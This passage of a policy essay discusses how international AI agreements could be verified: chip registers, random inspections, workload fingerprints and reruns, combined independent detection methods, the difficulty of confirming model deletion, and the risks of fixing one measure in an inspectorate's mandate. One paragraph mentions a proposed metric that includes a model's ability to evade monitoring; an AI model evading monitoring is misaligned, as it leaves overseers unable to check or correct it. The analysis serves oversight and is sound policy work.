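1. Chip makers report the serial number and buyer of every advanced chip, which gives inspectors a register to compare with what they find.
2. Inspectors visit data centres and check a random sample of chips against the register. Missing chips could be a sign of a hidden site.
3. The operator declares what each group of chips is doing and regularly submits a digital fingerprint of the work. The fingerprint reveals nothing about the content but would no longer match if the operator altered the records later.
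4. Inspectors choose some periods at random and rerun the work on machines that both sides trust. The results should match the fingerprints.

As in New START inspections, the company has to make its declaration before inspectors randomly choose which periods to check. If they recheck a random 1 per cent of periods, a company that has falsified 300 of them has a 95 per cent chance of being caught at least once (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). Rechecking means rerunning the work, and large computations do not always give exactly the same answer twice, so the parties would have to agree on how much difference to tolerate.

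*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check compliance. One relies on security features inside the chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, including whistleblowers. If each method independently had a 40 per cent chance of detecting a violation, all six together would have a 95 per cent chance. Someone diverting a warhead needs to beat only the weakest of IPNDV's 14 steps, but a company running a secret training programme would have to get past all six methods. Verifiers lose some of this advantage if the methods share a weakness, such as a corrupted chip register.

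Much of the technology for verifying AI agreements does not exist yet or has had little testing against people trying to defeat it. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), Scher and Thiergart argue that access can often make up for missing technology. Inspectors can stand in the data centre if no tamper-proof monitoring device is ready. This is a fair answer to the claim that verification must wait for better chips, but the US-Russian record suggests that governments can find it harder to grant access than to build a device, especially where military work runs on the same machines.

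The number of operations used in training may also become a poor guide to a model's capability. According to 机器之心, Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, disclosed in December that most Claude models released in 2026 had taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, in many cases far fewer. These included models that advanced the frontier. If the computing needed for a given capability fell by two-thirds each year, the 100,000-chip project would need about 11,000 chips two years later. Inspectors would then have to watch ever smaller data centres, many of them doing ordinary business.

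A more basic problem is that software is easy to copy. A model with a trillion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, takes up about two terabytes at two bytes per parameter and fits on a portable drive. A country can invite inspectors to watch it destroy a warhead, but no inspector could confirm that a company had deleted every copy of a model, so nuclear-style disarmament is close to impossible to verify for AI once a model exists.

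Verification could still work for large-scale uses of a copied model, because the model needs chips to run. An organisation that wanted a million copies working on research would need a large data centre, which inspectors might find. Such a system would resemble controls on fissile material more than the dismantling of warheads, with chips as the scarce ingredient. It would not detect uses that need only one copy, such as planning a cyberattack, so verification would be most useful before or during training and when companies run models at scale.

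### Naming a body too early

The last objection is that naming an inspectorate now might give it the wrong task. In 2023 President Biden ordered American companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, a requirement that Trump later revoked. An agency created that year to look only for runs above that threshold would have missed most of the Claude models released in 2026. Perplexity might become just as poor a measure. An agency tends to defend the measure it was set up to apply, and its members may be slow to agree on another.

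AI capabilities relevant to AI R&D are becoming harder to measure, as the full title of METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) states. According to oaoage, Kaplan's alternative to a single number would combine overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. This combination would probably be harder to cheat than perplexity alone, but applying it would require more judgement.

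The objection is a good reason not to write one measure permanently into an agency's founding rules, but a weaker reason to leave the task with nobody, because an agency's mandate can be broader than its current measure. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans toxic chemicals intended as weapons whether or not they appear on its lists, and the parties can update the lists. The EU's AI Act similarly sets a threshold of 10²⁵ operations for presuming that a model poses special risks, and lets the Commission change that threshold. A body for AI could be assigned to verify whatever limits the parties agree on, with a separate technical group to revise the measures.

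Companies or governments might name a body that China would reject, or one without the skill to read training code. To avoid this, they could leave the choice open, as the parties to the nuclear ban treaty have done. But they have less time than those parties, because OpenAI and Anthropic are already training the models a limit would apply to.

As a fairly small first assignment, the companies that signed the White House accord could choose an outside body to recalculate each company's score on the same text, and let it publish any company's refusal. They could do this before agreeing on a number. The arrangement would not cover Chinese developers or hidden models, and a company could still withdraw. But it would settle who measures, and that body could gain experience before anyone had to rule on a breach.
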